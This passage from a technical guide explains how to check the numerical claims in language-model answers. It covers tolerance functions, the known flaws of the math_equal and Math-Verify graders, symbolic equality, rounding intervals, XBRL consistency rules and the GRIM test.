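The doubling time from the earlier example, ln 2 / ln 1.3, can't be written exactly as a fraction or a decimal. `Decimal` can calculate both logarithms to 28 digits, far more than needed to reject 2.53 years. SymPy can evaluate a numeric expression to any number of digits if the expression contains no floats, according to *Numerical evaluation*, a guide to the library. If 0.1 has entered the calculation as a float, asking for 50 digits only shows more digits of the error.

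### The two isclose functions

When exact types aren't practical, the checker needs a tolerance, the largest difference at which two values still count as equal. An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount, such as half a penny. A relative tolerance is proportional to the size of the numbers. Python's `math.isclose` and the function of the same name in NumPy, a library for numerical computing, both use the two kinds together, but they combine them differently:

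```python
# math.isclose, with rel_tol=1e-9 and abs_tol=0.0
abs(a - b) <= max(rel_tol * max(abs(a), abs(b)), abs_tol)

# numpy.isclose, with rtol=1e-5 and atol=1e-8
abs(a - b) <= atol + rtol * abs(b)
```

The default relative tolerance is 10,000 times larger in NumPy's `isclose` than in Python's `math.isclose`, so a developer who swaps one function for the other can get different results.

Python's version measures the difference against the larger of the two values, so their order doesn't matter. NumPy's version uses the second argument, `b`, as the reference. With a relative tolerance of 0.1, `numpy.isclose(9, 10, rtol=0.1)` is true because the allowed difference is a tenth of 10, but `numpy.isclose(10, 9, rtol=0.1)` is false because the allowed difference is a tenth of 9. Barker (2015) proposed adding `isclose` to Python in *PEP 485*. He accepts that an asymmetric test suits checking whether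 a result is within some percentage of a known value, but he chose the symmetric form because it is less likely to surprise people. The choice hardly affects the result when the tolerance is small, but a checker that uses NumPy should still put the reference second.

The functions differ most near zero. Suppose a model writes that two payments of £0.10 and £0.20 exactly cancel a debt of £0.30. In floats, `0.1 + 0.2 - 0.3` is about 5.6 × 10^-17, and `math.isclose` with its defaults returns `False` when comparing this with 0. It does so for any nonzero number, because the default tolerance is a small fraction of the larger number, and the difference from 0 is the whole number. For money in pounds, setting `abs_tol=0.005` would solve this.

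NumPy's default absolute tolerance of 10^-8 accepts that remainder, but it causes false acceptances among small numbers. With the default settings, `numpy.isclose(1e-9, 2e-9)` is true, although one number is twice the other. NumPy's documentation includes this example as a warning. A checker could easily have this problem after converting nanometres to metres. NumPy adds the absolute and relative tolerances, which contribute equally when the reference is 0.001. Below that, the absolute tolerance contributes more.

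Barker left Python's absolute tolerance at zero because no single value suits every scale, and a nonzero default could let tests pass when they shouldn't. With a default of zero, the first comparison with zero fails and the programmer has to pick a value. The same default seems right for a checker, provided somebody looks at the failures.

Rounding can also change the result of a test that uses a tolerance, when the difference is right at the limit. `math.isclose(1.1, 1.0, abs_tol=0.1)` is false because `1.1 - 1.0` evaluates to 0.10000000000000009. Passing fractions to `isclose` doesn't help, since the function converts them to floats first. A checker that needs an exact boundary should subtract the fractions itself and compare the difference with a tolerance that is also a fraction.

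Some languages build a tolerance into their equality operator. According to Wolfram's *Equal*, the Wolfram Language treats two approximate numbers of ordinary precision as equal if they differ in at most their last seven binary digits. The same expression can therefore give different results in two languages.

### Why one relative tolerance cannot serve every claim

Many graders use a relative tolerance of 10^-4, or 0.01%. It accepts 10,001 for 10,000, because the difference of 1 is just within the limit, but rejects 101 for 100, where the difference is also 1. The table shows how far a number can be from various reference values at this tolerance and at the 0.5% that would be needed for the bus company's fare income.

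| Reference | Allowed difference at 0.01% | Allowed difference at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 84 buses | 0.0084 | 0.42 |
| The year 2026 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 10,000 leaflets | 1 | 50 |
| 3,200,000 passengers | 320 | 16,000 |
| £4,480,000 | £448 | £22,400 |

The model rounded the fare income to £4.5 million, which is £20,000 more than the exact product. With a tolerance of 0.01%, the checker would reject this correct claim. With a tolerance of 0.5%, it would accept the claim but also accept 2016 where the correct year is 2026. No tolerance in between works, because any that is wide enough for the income also allows an error of nine years.

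Years, identifiers and counts written out in full need exact equality. If a model adds 1,204,311 and 1,995,702 passengers and writes 3,200,014, the total is wrong by one and the check should fail. An identifier such as an account number is best compared as text, since converting "00417" to a number removes the zeros and a float may not store a long identifier exactly. Measured or rounded quantities need some tolerance, which is better based on the digits printed in the claim than on a fixed percentage.

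Whether a number must match exactly depends on how the sentence states it. A count of 3,200,013 passengers needs an exact match when it is written in full, but not when it is rounded to "3.2 million passengers."

### The math_equal grader

Many projects that test models on mathematics problems share a Python function, `math_equal`, which compares a model's final answer with the reference answer. Its opening comment credits earlier code from the MATH benchmark, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers have copied it between projects. VLMEvalKit's *grader.py* carries copyright notices from both NVIDIA and Microsoft, and ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* describes itself as a simplified version of the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models from Alibaba. The function is worth reading closely because someone building an arithmetic checker may be tempted to copy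 it too.

An early version starts by removing commas from both answers and trying to convert them to floats. This converts "3,200,000" correctly, but it also turns "1,2", which might be a list of two solutions, into 12.

If both conversions succeed, the function compares the numbers in a way equivalent to this:

```python
def numbers_match(answer, reference):
    targets = (reference / 100, reference, reference * 100)
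    return any(math.isclose(t, answer, rel_tol=1e-4) for t in targets)
```

The first and third targets are meant to let 0.12 match 12%, but by default the function applies them to every number, even when the question doesn't involve percentages. In the dog-food problem, where the reference answer is 147 kilograms, the function would also accept 1.47 and 14,700. The tolerance then widens each target. If the reference is 10,000, the function accepts 205 different whole numbers: 100, the three from 9,999 to 10,001, and the 201 from 999,900 to 1,000,100.

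When both answers are plain numbers, the function stops here and returns true or false. Otherwise, it deletes curly brackets and parentheses from both strings and accepts the answer if the resulting text is identical. This makes `{5}` match `5`, but it also makes `2*(3+4)` match `2*3+4`, although the first is 14 and the second is 10. For lists in matching brackets, the function compares the items one by one, so each item can separately be a hundred times too large and still pass.

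The function then compares the two strings symbolically. It has SymPy parse both, first as LaTeX and then as ordinary expressions, and accepts the answer if `simplify(a - b)` equals 0. This step runs `parse_expr` on whatever the model wrote, despite the security risk described earlier.

If simplification is inconclusive, the function evaluates both expressions as numbers and compares them again with a relative tolerance of 10^-3. This is ten times wider than the tolerance for plain numbers, so the result can depend on how the answer is written. If the reference is 1001, the function rejects 1001.5 but accepts the same value written as the LaTeX fraction 2003/2, because only the fraction is compared using the wider tolerance. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation of another grader, lists both forms among the test cases that the grader must reject. That grader's default relative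 tolerance is 10^-9, with a separate one of 10^-3 for percentages.

The fallback also accepts approximations to exact answers. For example, it accepts 41/29 (about 1.41379) when the correct answer is the square root of 2 (about 1.41421).

`math_equal` has no separate result for an answer it can't process. It catches the error, continues with its remaining checks, and returns false if nothing matches. If the optional one-second limit on the symbolic step is on, a timeout also counts as a mismatch. A researcher who sees only the final score can't tell these cases from wrong answers.

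inclusionAI distributes a later version with AReaL, its software for training models. This one uses 10^-4 in the fallback too, so it rejects both 2003/2 for 1001 and 41/29 for the square root of 2. It keeps the division and multiplication by 100 and the deletion of brackets. A comment in the code notes that the relative tolerance has a significant effect on results for GSM-Hard, the set of school problems with large numbers. That is easy to believe: for a reference answer of 5,037,002.83, the function accepts anything within about 504.

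A stricter rule, now disabled, follows that comment. If the reference was a whole number, the rule rounded the model's answer to a whole number and required the two to agree within 0.0001. It would have rejected an answer of 10,001 when the reference was 10,000.

A few false acceptances may not matter much in grading, because a model that gets a problem wrong is seldom off by as little as 0.01%. But an arithmetic checker is meant to catch such small errors, including a wrong last digit, so `math_equal` suits it poorly. Anyone who uses it for this purpose should at least turn off the function's optional percentage rule and compare counts exactly.

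### Math-Verify and its settings

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, developed a different grader called *Math-Verify*. It first compares the two answers as text and tests whether they are the same expression in SymPy. It then compares their numerical values at a chosen precision and tries to simplify their difference to zero. It also converts percentages where it can, so 10% becomes 0.1. This is safer than trying three targets for every number, because the conversion depends on a percent sign in the text.

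The numerical step rounds to a fixed number of decimal places instead of applying a relative tolerance. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, which wraps Math-Verify for an agent-building toolkit, rounds floats to six places by default and sets the numeric precision to 15. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* lists a precision of 5 and rounding to 10 places for one training environment. Reproducing a score therefore requires knowing these settings as well as the library.

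Comparing numbers to six decimal places is strict for large numbers and loose for very small ones. The table shows the results of applying the rules covered so far to the same five pairs, using the early version of `math_equal`.

| Answer | Reference | `math.isclose` | `numpy.isclose` | `math_equal` | Both rounded to six places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 10,000 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
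| 100,001 | 100,000 | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| 2003/2 | 1001 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| 0.5 | 50 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| 0.000000001 | 0.000000002 | fail | pass | fail | pass |

Rounding both values before comparing them can also make close numbers count as different and more distant ones count as equal. To six decimal places, 0.12345649 and 0.12345651 round to 0.123456 and 0.123457, while 0.12345651 and 0.12345749, which are almost fifty times further apart, both round to 0.123457. Testing whether the difference is within a tolerance avoids this problem.

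An early user of Math-Verify reported that it rejected 100/3 when the reference was 33.3. One of the library's maintainers proposed inferring the rounding from the digits in the reference, but later decided against it. hynky1999 (2025) explained in *Allow precission inference from gold* that the rule could produce many false positives, and that users can instead tell the model how many decimals to give. This makes sense for a benchmark, whose makers write the questions. A checker that receives finished text can't specify the number of decimals, so it has to interpret the printed digits.

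The early `math_equal` also rejects 100/3 for 33.3, but only because of floating-point error. The two differ by 1/30, which is exactly a thousandth of 100/3, so in exact arithmetic the pair just meets the tolerance of 10^-3. In floating-point arithmetic, the computed difference is slightly too large.

In the same report, Math-Verify wrongly accepted the answer 1 when the reference was 2½, presumably because it parsed the mixed number as 2 × ½. No tolerance would have prevented this error.

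The order of the two answers matters in Math-Verify, as it does in `numpy.isclose`, though for different reasons. Math-Verify accepts a chain of equalities ending in 101 when the reference is 101, but rejects 101 alone when the reference is the chain. It also rejects an inequality when the reference is an interval. Hugging Face explains that a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise get credit for repeating the question.

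The choice of grader can change a benchmark score considerably. Hugging Face reports results on the MATH dataset of 8.0% with a grader called Harness, 12.9% with Qwen's and 13.3% with its own, Math-Verify, which it describes as the most accurate. A higher score alone doesn't show that a grader is more accurate, since accepting wrong answers also raises scores. The README lists strict format requirements, limited parsing and inflexible comparison as causes of the gap, so numerical tolerance may explain little of it.

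### Symbolic equality

Some answers are formulas or exact values such as 2√2, and comparing them takes algebra. The usual method is to subtract one expression from the other and simplify. For x/7 + 2/7 and (x + 2)/7, the difference simplifies to 0, so they are equal for every x.

A result other than 0 doesn't always mean that the two values differ, because simplification may not apply the rule that a particular pair needs. For example, √(5 + 2√6) equals √2 + √3, as squaring both sides confirms. Recognising this takes a rule for roots inside roots, which SymPy has in a separate function, `sqrtdenest`. A program that doesn't apply the rule is left with a long expression whose value is zero, and `simplify(a - b) == 0` is then false even though the numbers are equal. The checker should report such a case as not checkable unless it has other evidence that the values differ.

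Better rules can't remove this gap completely. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no procedure can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all values of its variable. The class contains expressions built from rational numbers, π, ln 2 and a variable x using addition, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. The theorem doesn't make any particular pair of formulas undecidable. It is also irrelevant to most arithmetic claims, because adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing known fractions always gives another fraction, and two fractions are easy to compare.

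For expressions without variables, a high-precision calculation can often resolve a mismatch. Two values calculated to 50 digits are unequal if they clearly differ in the tenth digit, and very probably equal if all 50 digits agree, though agreement isn't a proof. Ordinary floats provide much weaker evidence. For example, e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which has the same float representation as the whole number ending in 744. Even 28 digits are too few to show the difference.

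When expressions contain a variable x, a program can substitute several numbers for x and compare the results. One clear disagreement proves that the expressions are different, but different expressions can still agree at the chosen points. For example, x and x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) agree at 1, 2 and 3, but at 4 they give 4 and 10. Choosing random points from a wide range makes such a coincidence unlikely. SymPy's `equals` method, which inclusionAI's version of the grader uses alongside `simplify`, also tests expressions at random points.

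A checker that samples only positive numbers can miss a difference between two formulas. For example, √(x²) equals x at every positive number, but at −2 it equals 2. Whether the two should count as equal depends on what x stands for. Simplifying √(x²) to x is correct for a number of passengers, which can't be negative, but can be wrong for a change in passenger numbers. By default, SymPy makes no assumption about a variable's sign and leaves √(x²) as it is, but it simplifies the expression to x if x is declared positive. The checker should take any such assumption from the text or the question and record it with its verdict, because assuming x is positive just to make two formulas match could hide a real error.

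## Deciding whether a rounded figure is correct

A checker can work out a separate tolerance for each claim from the number's printed precision, meaning the place value of its last written digit. A single relative tolerance would not suit both a rounded income of £4.5 million and a passenger count written out in full.

### Exact operands

A printed result is correctly rounded if it equals the exact value rounded to the printed precision. The checker tests whether the printed and exact values differ by no more than half a unit in the last printed digit. For £4.5 million, half a unit is £50,000, so the figure passes when the exact product is £4,480,000. A claim of £4.4 million would fail because it is £80,000 too low. A claim of £4.47 million would also fail, even though it is closer to the exact value than £4.5 million is, because the correct figure at that precision is £4.48 million.

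Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026), in *ENGTRACE*, applied this rule to the working in models' solutions to engineering problems. One of their examples is 0.92979 to the power 2/3, which is 0.95263 to five decimals. The rule accepts 0.9526 and rejects 0.95300. It would also accept 0.953, since that is the right value to three decimals. The two extra zeros in 0.95300 claim more precision and make the number wrong. A checker that has already converted the text to a float can't see this, because 0.953 and 0.95300 are the same float. It needs the digits as text:

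```python
from decimal import Decimal
from fractions import Fraction

def interval(printed, scale=1):
    unit = Fraction(10) ** Decimal(printed).as_tuple().exponent
    value = Fraction(printed)
    return (value - unit / 2) * scale, (value + unit / 2) * scale

def correctly_rounded(exact, printed, scale=1):
    low, high = interval(printed, scale)
    return low <= exact <= high
```

The function `interval` returns the lowest and highest values that the printed number could stand for. `correctly_rounded(4480000, "4.5", 10**6)` is true because "4.5" with a scale of a million covers values from 4,450,000 to 4,550,000. Whole counts need no special treatment. "3200014" covers 3,200,013.5 to 3,200,014.5, and the only whole number in that range is 3,200,014.

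Gull and colleagues compared their rule with fixed tolerances on solutions that had the right final answer but sometimes contained wrong steps, which engineers had labelled by hand. They found that 82% of the steps that the rounding rule flagged were wrong, and that it caught 43% of all the wrong steps. These figures fell to 35% and 11% with a relative tolerance of 0.1%, and to 17% and 4% with a tolerance of 1%. The looser test also raised a larger share of false alarms, probably in part because a fixed percentage rejects correct but coarse roundings, such as 0.3 for one third, while it accepts slips in the last digits of longer numbers.

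### Ties and truncation

Sometimes the exact value is halfway between two numbers the writer could print. Half-up, the rule most people learn at school, rounds 0.125 to 0.13. Half-even picks the neighbour whose last digit is even, which is 0.12. Python's `round` uses half-even, so `round(0.125, 2)` gives 0.12. A float can store 0.125 exactly, so floating-point error doesn't affect this result. Truncation, which drops the remaining digits, also gives 0.12.

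| Exact value | Half-up | Half-even | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.135 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.128 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The function above includes both ends of the interval, so it accepts both 0.12 and 0.13 for 0.125. This seems the right default because the text rarely shows which convention the writer's software followed, and the two conventions differ only at exact ties.

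Truncation needs more caution because it differs from rounding for about half of all values. If a checker allowed both, "£4.4 million" could mean anything from £4.35 million to just under £4.5 million, and the wrong fare income would pass. It is better to assume rounding to the nearest digit unless the text indicates otherwise, as when it gives ages in completed years.

The question can also require rounding in one direction. Carrying 120 people in buses with 50 seats takes 3 buses, although 120 / 50 is 2.4. The checker has to round up in its calculation, or it will reject the right answer.

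### Zeros at the end of a number

Suppose a model multiplies 37 by 32 and writes 1,200. The exact product is 1,184, which is 1,200 to the nearest hundred but 1,180 to the nearest ten. The printed number doesn't show which precision the model intended:

| Precision of "1,200" | Values it could stand for |
|---|---|
| Nearest whole number | 1,199.5 to 1,200.5 |
| Nearest ten | 1,195 to 1,205 |
| Nearest hundred | 1,150 to 1,250 |

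The `interval` function always assumes the narrowest range, so it would reject this claim.

Companies avoid the ambiguity when they file accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each figure for software to read. Each figure has a "decimals" property that gives its precision. According to *Calculations 1.1* (2022), a specification from XBRL International, which maintains the format, a value of 5,000 with decimals of −3 stands for anything from 4,500 to 5,500. With decimals of 0, it stands for anything from 4,999.5 to 5,000.5.

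In ordinary prose, a checker has to infer a figure's intended precision from clues. Words like "about" and "roughly" suggest coarse rounding. If the other numbers in the same list are 1,317 and 984, then 1,200 is probably meant to be exact to the last digit too. Without such clues, the checker can try each precision in turn. The claim passes if it is correct at the finest precision and fails if it is wrong even at the coarsest. Otherwise, the verdict depends on the precision, so the claim is not checkable, and the checker should report the precision at which it would be correct.

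Trailing zeros after the decimal point can also disappear. Python displays `round(3.404, 2)` as 3.4, so a model that copies this output will print one decimal place for a figure rounded to two. When the number is the claimed result, the missing zero only widens the interval of accepted values. This may let a small error through but can't cause a false rejection.

### Rounded operands

Many of the operands in a report are themselves rounded, and the printed figures may then fail to add up even though each is correct. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* (2022) illustrates this with a balance sheet:

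| | Actual value | Printed, € million | Possible values, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debtors | €12,141,123 | 12.1 | 12.05 to 12.15 |
| Cash | €45,441,321 | 45.4 | 45.35 to 45.45 |
| Current assets | €57,582,444 | 57.6 | 57.55 to 57.65 |

The two printed operands add up to 57.5, but the printed total is 57.6. To allow for rounding, a checker can treat each printed number as an interval. Adding the operands' lower ends gives 57.40, and adding their upper ends gives 57.60, so the true total must be between these values. The printed total stands for a value between 57.55 and 57.65. The two intervals overlap between 57.55 and 57.60, so the three figures are consistent, meaning that at least one set of unrounded values fits all of them. A printed total of 57.7 would fail the check because it would stand for at least 57.65, which is above the maximum sum of 57.60.

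XBRL's original rule instead required software to add the reported operands, round the sum to the precision of the total and compare the two. In most cases the operands already had that precision, so rounding their sum changed nothing and the printed figures had to add up exactly. Correct reports therefore produced warnings. Calculations 1.1, which XBRL International finalised in February 2023, replaced this test with a check for whether intervals overlap. According to CtrlPrint, a maker of reporting software, the European Union's reporting manual now says that companies "shall" use Calculations 1.1.

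Calculations 1.1 includes both ends of each interval, as the function above does, so that the software needn't know how a company rounds ties. According to the specification, this makes the check lax in some edge cases. Truncation is a separate setting, and one setting applies to the whole report. The choice of setting can change the result. For example, a total of 57.4 is consistent with the two operands if the company rounds but not if it truncates, because the operands must then have added up to at least 57.5 before truncation.

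The standard also replaced the old rule of skipping any calculation with a repeated figure. The new rule uses only the values that fit every version of the figure. For example, a value given as both 5,000 to the nearest thousand and 5,500 to the nearest hundred must lie between 5,450 and 5,500. Chatbots often repeat a figure with different rounding. If an answer gives the fare income as £4.5 million in one sentence and £4.48 million in another, a checker can use the narrower interval, from £4.475 million to £4.485 million, in later calculations.

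XBRL International warns that false alarms can still occur when a report omits some of the figures that belong in a total, and it advises people to review each inconsistency. A program that checks arithmetic in prose can also raise false alarms if its extraction step misses an operand.

### Ratios and other formulas

Calculations 1.1 covers totals and subtotals. XBRL US's *Calculated Ratio Consistency Checks* (2026) extends the method to division for American company reports. The rule, DQC 0227, was released in March 2026 and took effect on 1 June. It finds the numerator and denominator of a reported ratio, such as earnings per share, in the same report. It then calculates the lowest and highest ratios the two could give and flags an error if this range doesn't overlap the interval of the reported ratio. It skips the check if either operand is missing or zero.

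In the example from XBRL US, a company reports earnings of $123,000, 100,000 shares and earnings per share of $1.25. The quotient is $1.23, so the rule reports an error. It would accept $1.24, because it adds a tolerance of one cent to per-share amounts. This tolerance prevents some false alarms, but it allows larger relative errors when the ratio is small. If the true earnings per share were 3 cents, the rule would also accept 4 cents, an error of a third.

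For positive numbers, the lowest quotient comes from the lowest numerator and the highest denominator, and the highest quotient comes from the opposite ends. A more general method is to calculate the formula for every combination of lower and upper ends:

```python
from itertools import product

def possible_range(formula, *operands):
    results = [formula(*ends) for ends in product(*operands)]
    return min(results), max(results)

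def overlap(a, b):
    return a[0] <= b[1] and b[0] <= a[1]
```

*Statistical heartburn*, a critique of four articles about a pizza buffet study, used such bounds when recalculating test statistics from rounded means and standard deviations.

Trying combinations also avoids an error that occurs when an operand appears twice in a formula. Suppose two numbers print as 2 and 1, and a model gives the first as a share of their sum. Finding the ranges of the numerator and the sum separately puts the share between 1.5/4 and 2.5/2, or 38% to 125%. The upper limit is impossible because it uses 2.5 for the first number in the numerator but 1.5 in the sum. `possible_range` uses the same value in both places and gives 50% to 83%.

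The function is reliable only if the result always rises or always falls as each operand increases. For x(1 − x), the highest value may be inside the interval rather than at an end. A denominator that could be zero is also a problem. A printed "0" stands for −0.5 to 0.5, and dividing by those two ends gives finite numbers, although the possible quotients are unbounded. The checker should test for this before dividing and return "not checkable".

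### How much an interval lets through

Using intervals prevents false rejections but lets more wrong figures pass. Suppose a model writes that passenger numbers rose "from 3.2 to 4.1 million, up 28%". Treating the operands as exact gives 28.1%. Treating them as intervals gives a range from 4.05/3.25 − 1, or 24.6%, to 4.15/3.15 − 1, or 31.7%. Since the percentage is also rounded, the checker would accept any whole number from 25% to 32%.

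Such a check still catches some serious mistakes. If the model had divided the increase by the new figure instead of the old one, its answer of 22% would fail. But an answer of 30% instead of 28% would pass. When the operands are small, the check can be useless. For example, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 million is consistent with any growth between 0% and 400%. The checker should report the accepted range with each pass, and return "not checkable" when the range is too wide for a pass to mean much.

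Sums become harder to check as the number of operands grows, because each operand adds its own rounding error. The table applies to sums in which every figure, including the total, is given in millions to one decimal place. The last column gives the standard deviation of the gap between the printed total and the sum of the printed operands, assuming that rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over each rounding interval.

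| Operands | True total, relative to the printed sum | Largest gap accepted | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | ±0.25 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 10 | ±0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 100 | ±5 | 5.0 | 0.29 |

With ten operands, a gap of 0.5 is possible but extremely unlikely, since almost every operand would have to be off by nearly the maximum in the same direction. A checker could report any gap of more than about four standard deviations as suspicious without failing it. This only makes sense if the errors really are independent. If a table lists the same rounded price ten times, each entry has the same error and the gap can easily reach its limit. (For long sums, the checker should add the lower ends and the upper ends directly. Trying every combination for 100 operands would take 2^100 calculations.)

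The statcheck program, which looks for errors in psychology articles by recalculating p-values, also allows for rounding. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", where t is the test statistic and 28 is its degrees of freedom, a number related to the sample size. A t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which contradicts the claim. But the printed 2.0 could stand for anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498. Since part of this range is below .05, statcheck doesn't report an error.

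The p-value falls below .05 only when t is above about 2.048, and such values make up less than 2% of the interval from 1.95 to 2.05. The article could be correct, but only by an unusual coincidence. This leniency suits a program that might publicly attribute an error to a researcher. A developer might reasonably report such cases when the only consequence is that someone rechecks a chatbot's sum.

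### Carried precision

The checker can often use an exact value instead of an interval, because the text shows how a rounded operand was calculated. Suppose the model had added "With 84 buses, that is £53,333 per bus" to its answer on the bus company. The printed income divided by 84 is £53,571, so a checker that treats printed operands as exact would reject the claim. But the model divided the unrounded product from the previous sentence of its answer, £4,480,000, which does give £53,333.

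This is carried precision, which means calculating with unrounded values from earlier steps while printing the rounded ones. It is good practice, since rounding after every step lets errors build up. An interval check would accept £53,333, but it would also accept every other whole number of pounds from £52,976 to £54,167. Recomputing from the earlier step is a much stricter test.

To do this, the checker has to keep the unrounded value it computed for each claim and record which later operands refer to it. It can then try three tests in order:

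1. Treat all printed operands as exact. A claim of £53,571 per bus would pass.
2. Replace each operand that came from an earlier claim with the unrounded value. The £53,333 passes.
3. Treat the rounded operands as intervals. A claim of £53,452 would pass only here, and the checker should mark it as weakly supported.

Each additional test makes it more likely that a wrong figure will pass by coincidence. Three operands, each with a printed and an unrounded value, produce eight combinations. The checker should therefore replace an operand only when its name and unit match the earlier result. A matching number alone is not enough, because an unrelated 4.5 million elsewhere in the answer would also match.

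If the model had wrongly given the fare income as £4.6 million and then written £54,762 per bus, the division would be correct for the printed income. The checker should fail the income, pass the division and note that the division depends on a failed claim. Otherwise, one early mistake could produce a long list of failures.

In EngTrace, Gull and colleagues found that only 12 of 3,077 arithmetic flags in solutions with correct final answers were false alarms caused by carried precision. This probably understates how often models carry unrounded values, because their check doesn't hold a result to more precision than its operands can determine, so it would have left many such cases unflagged. When they dropped this exemption and went by the displayed digits alone, the check found 65% of the wrong steps instead of 43%, but the share of its flags that were right fell from 82% to 58%.

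### EngTrace's two rules

EngTrace uses different rules for the calculations within a solution and for its final answer. The arithmetic check splits an expression like a = b = c at the equals signs and skips any part that contains symbols. It recomputes the rest with SymPy from the operands as printed, and flags a printed result that is not the recomputed value correctly rounded to the printed precision. When a step converts units, the check applies the conversion factor before comparing.

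In one solution, a model divided 2.1155 × 10^-5 by 3.128 × 10^-19 and wrote 6.762 × 10^-5. The printed operands give 6.763 × 10^13, so the check flags the step. The researchers also ran the check on the 2,250 reference solutions, and it flagged none of the 6,875 calculations it read. This suggests that the check rarely rejects correct calculations, although it may do so more often in a model's prose, which has a less regular format than the reference solutions.

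For the final answer, EngTrace compares the model's number ŷ with the reference answer y. It accepts the answer if, for some unit factor c,

```text
|c·ŷ − y|  ≤  max( 0.002·|y|,  min( c·u(ŷ), 0.01·|y| ),  u(y) )
```

Here u(x) is one unit in the last printed digit of x, and c allows for answers in another unit, such as millimetres instead of metres. If the units already match, c is 1. The answer may then differ from the reference by the largest of three amounts:

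- 0.2% of the reference
- one unit in the last digit of the model's answer, but no more than 1% of the reference
- one unit in the last digit of the reference

The comparison ignores the sign of both numbers. If the question specifies how to round, the answer must have exactly those digits.

The reference answer for the bus company's new fare income was £4.68 million. The table compares this formula with the correct-rounding rule.

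| Answer | Correct rounding of £4.68 million? | EngTrace's final-answer rule |
|---|---|---|
| £4.7 million | yes | accept |
| £4.69 million | no | accept |
| £4.72 million | no | reject |
| £5 million | yes | reject |

The formula accepts £4.69 million because it allows an error of a whole unit in the last digit, where correct rounding allows half a unit. This makes sense for a final answer, since a student or model that rounded sensibly along the way may be off by one in the last digit. The formula rejects £5 million because of the 1% limit. That figure is too coarse to show that the model solved the problem, but it is correct to the nearest million, so it should pass a check of arithmetic claims.

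The extra leniency can let incorrect answers pass. In a question about the average time spent in a queue, the unrounded answer was 3.4475 minutes and the reference was 3.45. A model answered 3.44, which the formula accepted because it differed from the reference by one unit in the last digit. Both engineers who reviewed the answer called it incorrect, since 3.4475 does not round to 3.44.

Gull and colleagues fitted only one constant in the formula, the 0.2%, to expert judgments. When they refitted it on each half of their labelled solutions, they got 0.15% and 0.20%, so the value is fairly stable for engineering problems. Someone grading another kind of answer would need to fit it again.

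### Testing whether a mean or percentage is possible

Rounding can also expose an error when one of the operands is missing. Suppose a model writes that 28 passengers rated the bus service from 1 to 7 and that the average was 3.47. The answer doesn't give the total of the ratings, so the checker can't recompute the average. But the ratings are whole numbers, so their total must be one too. A total of 97 gives 3.464, which rounds to 3.46, and a total of 98 gives exactly 3.50. No possible total gives 3.47, so the claim is wrong.

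Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced this method in *The GRIM test* to check psychology articles. GRIM stands for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. The test multiplies the printed mean by the number of answers, rounds the product to a whole number, divides that by the number of answers and compares the result with the printed mean. In interval form, a mean of 3.47 from 28 answers requires a total between 97.02 (3.465 × 28) and 97.30 (3.475 × 28), and no whole number is in that range.

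They applied the test to 71 suitable articles from leading journals and found at least one impossible mean in 36 of them. They then asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine. All nine articles contained at least one reporting error. This is good evidence that the method finds real mistakes, though authors who share their data may not be typical.

The test also works for percentages, which are more common in chatbots' answers. A model's claim that 31% of 12 drivers were late is impossible, because 3 of 12 is 25% and 4 of 12 is 33%. A percentage with one decimal place can fail the test for groups of up to about a thousand. Brown and Heathers give the example of 29.1% of 847 people, which is impossible because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

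Larger groups make the test weaker. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings after the decimal point can occur, so the test would catch about 72% of randomly mistyped decimals. With 75 answers it would catch 25%, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean is possible. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence than a failure.

A failed check shows that a figure is wrong only if the data were described correctly. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) discusses a dispute in which a critic assumed that each participant had given one rating. The researchers replied that each score averaged two or three ratings, which made some of the supposedly impossible means possible. Similarly, 3.47 would be possible if each of the 28 passengers had given four ratings, since 389 / 112 is 3.473. Ages can also cause false alarms,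 because some researchers record them with decimals.

A missing trailing zero matters more when checking whether a mean is possible than in an ordinary check. With 16 whole-number answers, a mean of 3.4 is possible, because totals of 54 and 55 both give means that round to it. If the writer meant 3.40, no total fits. The checker should use the wider interval, 3.35 to 3.45, unless other figures in the text show that the writer gives two decimals.

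A checker also has to allow for ties, because software rounds them in different ways. With 88 answers, a total of 275 gives a mean of exactly 3.125, which half-up rounding turns into 3.13 and the statistics language R rounds to 3.12. (Brown and Heathers mistakenly give the total as 297, but 297 / 88 is 3.375.) Brown and Heathers accept both results. The 2026 commentary accepts only half-up rounding and calls a mean that fails only because of a tie a "borderline failure". One of its examples is a reported mean of 5.67 from 40 people, where a total of 227 gives 5.675. But Python's `round(5.675, 2)` returns 5.67, because the stored float is slightly below 5.675. Ordinary software can therefore produce this mean from correct data, so a checker should accept it.

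## Units, percentages and scale

Suppose a model writes that a train's speed over "90 km in 45 minutes is 90 / 45 = 2 km/h". The division is right, so a checker that recomputes only the numbers would pass the claim. But 45 minutes is three quarters of an hour, so the speed is 120 km/h. The checker misses this error because the claim record described earlier has a unit for the result but none for the operands, so the record needs units for both.

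### How a units library works

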